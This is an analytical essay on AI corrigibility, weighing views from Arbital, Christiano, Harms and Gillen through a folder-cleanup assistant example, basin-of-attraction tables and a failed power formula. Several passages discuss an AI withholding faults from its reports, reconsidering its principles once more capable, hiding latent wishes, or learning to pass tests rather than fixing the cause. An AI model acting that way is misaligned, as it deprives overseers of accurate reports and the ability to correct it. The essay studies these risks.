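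In the folder example, such an assistant would ask about the archive because it might be wrong about what the user wants. It would show her the list of files and its reasons for removing them, because the mistake might be in those reasons. Neither behaviour would need a separate rule.

Ordinary uncertainty doesn't have this effect for long. Suppose the assistant puts p, the probability that she wants the archive deleted, at 0.97, above the 0.95 threshold for deleting without asking. It then allows for a 5 per cent chance that its own reasoning is faulty, in which case p would be 0.5. Its overall probability falls to 0.9465, so it asks. But if a good track record later convinces it that its reasoning fails only 1 per cent of the time, the overall probability rises to 0.9653 and it deletes the archive. Arbital's proposal requires a sense of possible error that the agent doesn't average into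 its probability like this, which is hard to formalise, according to Arbital.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, thinks that an agent could in principle stay permanently unsure about some parts of its own reasoning. He thinks this would be an impressive achievement in practice, since the same agent has to become confident about many other things. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to basing corrigibility on beliefs at all, because the agent is supposed to believe that its programmers know better than it does, and that may one day be false.

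### How much the principle would cover

The principle less easily accounts for reporting the failed backup, because the failure is a flaw in neither the assistant nor its plan. The assistant could reason that it might be wrong about what is irrelevant to the user, but that applies to every fact it comes across. To pick out the backup, it has to know what she cares about. The core Arbital describes is meant to be independent of the details of human values, and to be the same even if aliens were building the AI. Such a core could plausibly cover the AI's own errors and intentions, but probably not news about the rest of the world.

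*Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) describes a "deeply corrigible" agent that does what it was asked and avoids anything else it might be mistaken about. If this agent finds that part of its code would make it fill the universe with paperclips, it repairs the code or shuts down. It does the same if the code would make it create a happy and diverse civilisation, because nobody asked for that either. An agent this strict about its task might well not mention the backup.

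The same post distinguishes this agent from one that asks a lot of questions because it wants what humans want and isn't sure what that is. Both would ask about the archive, so a tester can't determine which kind she has by counting questions. She would learn more from seeing whether the agent reports a fault it has found in itself when it expects the fault to do good.

Arbital's main entry on corrigibility lists asking and telling as separate open problems rather than leaving them to the core principle. It illustrates asking with an old story about an image classifier trained to recognise tanks from photographs in which the tank pictures all happen to be darker than the others. The classifier should notice that "tank" and "low light" both fit the examples, and ask which one the user meant. The problem with telling is how to describe the likely result of an action without searching for the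 words that would have the greatest effect on the listener. The entry also leaves active help, such as rebuilding a broken shutdown button, out of its basic specification, since programmers might prefer an AI that is passive about its own shutdown. Harms disagrees, and regards volunteering thoughts and plans as one of the more prominent signs of corrigibility.

The difficulty with informing may be fundamental. Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, points out that a person's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence, so it is very hard to draw a principled line between giving her information that changes her goals and manipulating her into changing them. If the assistant mentions that most people keep their old archives, it gives her true and relevant information, but it probably also changes her answer. A simple principle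 of respecting her goals would work only if those goals stayed fixed while the AI talked to her.

*Corrigibility = Tool-ness?* (2024) offers another candidate for the single concept, that a thing is corrigible exactly to the extent that people can usefully think of it as a tool. This fits an agent that stays under control, but less obviously one that asks. Some tools do provide information, such as a fuel gauge, but the driver has to look at it.

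Experiments could provide evidence against a single principle behind all three behaviours. If a model learned such a principle from examples of asking, it should also begin to disclose its plans and report its mistakes without having seen examples of either. If a model learned to ask well but did not improve at the other two, that would suggest the three are separate skills. Trinh and colleagues found transfer from one type of task to another, but this doesn't settle the question because they trained and tested asking in both.

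### Whether anyone must be able to check it

Arbital's entry says that a model might learn the core from a manageable amount of training data, but calls the prospect of relying on this "unnerving". An AI that seemed corrigible while it was less capable than people might reconsider the principle once it became more intelligent and begin to do something extreme. According to the entry, it is unclear how anyone could test for that thoroughly enough. It therefore argues for a principle simple enough to formalise and check. Even then, it recommends keeping many particular safeguards, such as a suspend button that the AI wants to preserve, and treating the core as a second line of defence.

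Christiano shares the intuition that corrigibility has a simple core, but he takes it to mean that corrigible behaviour is easy to learn. He doesn't expect anyone to find a simple specification of corrigibility that an algorithm could use, and he doesn't think anyone has to. In his plan, people supervise the individual steps of an agent's reasoning, and the agent learns corrigibility along with the other habits of good reasoning.

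Christiano rejects the argument about reconsideration because he pictures the principle as shaping how the agent reasons, including how it reasons about principles, rather than as a statement the agent could examine. He suggests that this may be close to what Yudkowsky wants from many particular safeguards, once each man's assumptions are translated into the other's. An agent clever enough to study its own habits can still turn them into statements, as people often do with their upbringing, so Christiano's reply makes sudden reconsideration less likely without ruling it out.

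In 2017 he put the chance of a clean concept of corrigibility at "maybe 50–50", meaning one that people could state in advance and that would play an important part in analysing AI systems, though perhaps not in building them. He also thought that researchers could already write code that was reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably". Yudkowsky demands that researchers be able to know the code will work, so the two disagree more about how much doubt is acceptable than about what will probably happen.

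Christiano later came to suspect that informing is the core of corrigibility. In a remark that Gillen quotes, he says that "honestly tell me what's going on" seems to him to get at that core, and that lying about tampered sensors seems to be the central failure. He guessed that researchers would usually do better to work on eliciting latent knowledge, where the goal is much clearer. This is a sensible way to narrow the problem, but an AI could inform people honestly without ever asking them clarifying questions.

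Christiano expects agents to become more corrigible as they get better at prediction. It would be evidence against his view if successive models got better at predicting what people want to know but told them less of it. Astra's less revealing reasoning is at most weak evidence of such a trend.

Evidence against Yudkowsky's demand is harder to specify. Good behaviour in current models isn't evidence against it, because he worries about a later change. The best evidence would be repeated experiments in which researchers predicted that a particular increase in ability would break a trained disposition, brought about that increase in a contained setting, and found the disposition intact.

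MIRI's years of failed attempts, however, are some evidence that no simple formula for corrigibility exists. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) recalls a draft sentence that gave intuitions from MIRI's technical work as the real reason for its strong confidence that the problem is hard. But the 2015 work was a search among ways of combining utility functions, which Harms considers the wrong place to look.

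### Making corrigibility the only target

Harms agrees with much of Christiano's picture but disagrees that training an agent to serve people's preferences will make it corrigible. Since 2024 he has argued that developers should train for corrigibility directly and give the agent no other ultimate goal. The agent he describes shows all three behaviours. When someone orders coffee, it confirms what kind she wants, acts in ways she can see and follow, reports its own thoughts, and points out where its designers may have gone wrong. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the proposal to foundation models.

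His first reason is that human preferences are complicated, so a model in training is likely to settle on something simpler that merely correlates with them. A model trained to please the user of the folder might learn that she likes short, cheerful messages, and so not report a broken backup. His second reason concerns agents with a second goal. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Harms, a goal such as curing cancer creates drives that naturally work against corrigibility. If an assistant's goals are to finish the folder and to keep its user informed, every report delays the folder.

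The second reason doesn't apply to Christiano's act-based agent, which has no long-term goal to compete with the user's wish to be informed. The first does apply, because Christiano's "by construction" argument covers only an agent that has learned the user's preferences reasonably well. A drawback of Harms's approach is that his agent would help its overseer build a biological weapon if she confirmed that she understood the consequences and insisted. Its questions and warnings would have to prevent harm that other designs prevent by refusing.

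Researchers could test his objection fairly directly by training one copy of a model only to be corrigible and another to be corrigible and useful, then comparing how reliably each admits damage when doing so will end its task. If the second copy were just as reliable, even under strong pressure, there would be little reason to exclude other goals.

### A formula that failed

Harms also tried to supply the mathematics. He proposed that a corrigible agent should maximise the human's power, meaning how far her actions bring about what she values. His measure draws two sets of values at random, v and v′, and supposes that v′ are the ones she really has:

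Power = E[v(outcome if she acts on v)] − E[v(outcome if she acts on v′)]

Both terms judge the outcome by v. If her actions make no difference, the terms are equal and she has no power.

In the folder example, suppose each set of values is equally likely to favour deleting the archive or keeping it, and the assistant can tell both what she wants and what she says. An assistant that always obeys her instruction scores 5 on the first term and −2.5 on the second, so her power is 7.5. A second assistant obeys only when her instruction contradicts what she wants. When the two agree, it wrecks the whole folder, which is worth −100 to her whatever her values.

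| Assistant | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 5 | −2.5 | 7.5 |
| Wrecks the folder when she says what she wants | −47.5 | −100 | 52.5 |

The second assistant scores much higher under the formula. In the second term, she always acts on her real values, so the assistant always wrecks the folder. Because that term is subtracted, the damage raises the assistant's score. Real people usually ask for what they want, so the assistant would wreck nearly every folder it encountered.

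Harms described this flaw himself in November 2025, though in his example the agent would ruin the universe, not a folder. He considered dropping the second term. Without it, the agent would still have a reason to give the human a clear way to state her wishes, which is close to clarification. But while her words remained ambiguous, it might gather power for itself, because power is useful for most things she might turn out to want. He decided to keep the strategy but discard the formula.

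The episode gives Yudkowsky's demand some support. Harms could find the error on paper, before anyone had built a system on the formula, whereas a similar error in a trained disposition could not have been found by checking algebra. The episode also shows that a formal statement guarantees little by itself, because the formula had been public for more than a year and, as far as Harms knows, no other reader had noticed the error.

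### The basin of attraction

Christiano has a further reason for thinking that an exact formula is unnecessary. He compares corrigibility to a basin of attraction, a region in which a system moves towards the same resting place wherever it starts. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a distortion in those preferences persists. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it knows that she would like the approximation to improve. Developers therefore only need to build an agent close enough to corrigible to start inside the basin.

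The claim is easiest to test on an agent that is slightly wrong about what its user wants to be told. Suppose the assistant will find 40 small faults this year. The user wants to know about them, and each report is worth 0.5 to her. The assistant thinks she probably doesn't want to know, and that each unwanted report would lose 0.5. It can also ask her once, at the usual penalty of 1, and then do as she says. The table gives the value the assistant expects from each option.

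| Probability it gives to her wanting the reports | Report everything | Say nothing | Ask once | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −8 | 0 | 5 | Ask |
| 0.10 | −16 | 0 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.04 | −18.4 | 0 | −0.2 | Say nothing |

In the top two rows, the assistant is wrong about what she wants, and asking one question corrects the error for the rest of the year. An assistant whose own goal was to keep her untroubled would have no reason to ask, so Christiano's contrast holds. But the basin ends at a probability of 0.05. Just past that point, the assistant is only a little more confident than in the row above, yet it never finds out that it is wrong. The basin corrects errors about what she wants as long as the assistant doubts itself enough, but an assistant that misjudges how much to doubt itself can start outside the basin.

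Her feedback won't necessarily correct an assistant that reports too little. If it sent her reports she didn't want, she would complain after the first few, but she can't complain about reports she never received. Ordinary feedback therefore pushes an assistant towards saying less over time, and one irritable reply could knock it out of the basin. Christiano accepts that some small changes would do this, and he thinks designers should arrange things so that the likely errors are recoverable. For reporting, that probably means making the agent check periodically whether it was right to stay silent, however sure it is.

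The bottom of the basin can also move, because the user's wishes can change. A commenter asked Christiano whether a corrigible agent follows its user's original wishes or the ones she has after talking to it. For example, if an assistant reports no small faults for a year, its user may conclude that there are none worth hearing about. If it then asks whether she wants such reports, she will sincerely say no.

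### When the visible faults run out

Gillen accepts that developers will find and repair many faults in a roughly corrigible AI, but argues that the repairs will stop short of the faults that matter. He compares the developers to a shipbuilder who can test only on a lake. She soon fixes the leaks and the drag, but most of her work is preparing the ship for ten years of salt, wear and ocean storms, and that requires a theory of what storms do to ships. For an AI, the equivalent of the storms is the period after it has carried out large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does.

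An AI's honesty gives its developers limited help in predicting how it will change. A person may have a wish that she never thinks about because she has no chance of fulfilling it, and discover it only when her circumstances change. An AI with such a latent wish could answer every question truthfully today without disclosing the wish, because it has not yet noticed it. Gillen makes the same point about reading a model's chain of thought. In all three behaviours the agent passes on what it has noticed, and it is in much the same position as its developers in guessing how it will change.

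When developers find a model withholding something, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of that behaviour, but this can make matters worse. The behaviour goes away, but they can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test, and they have lost the evidence of the problem.

Gillen concludes that this route will almost certainly fail. His argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it rests on his own attempts to imagine hidden flaws, and he grants that such a search can overestimate the danger. He also agrees that each repair improves the odds somewhat. Harms, whose proposal relies on the basin too, now largely agrees with Gillen. Harms says that a small improvement in corrigibility may require a large change to the AI's mind, and that without better theory the useful feedback will disappear early.

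Developers could test Gillen's forecast by writing down, before a model begins a long stretch of independent research, which of its dispositions they expect to fail. If those failures didn't occur, or the model warned of them in time, his near-certainty would look misplaced. Christiano's basin claim would look doubtful if a model that had passed every test of reporting was found, after such a stretch, to have been omitting things from its reports. Somebody would have to discover the omissions by other means, since the reports would look complete.
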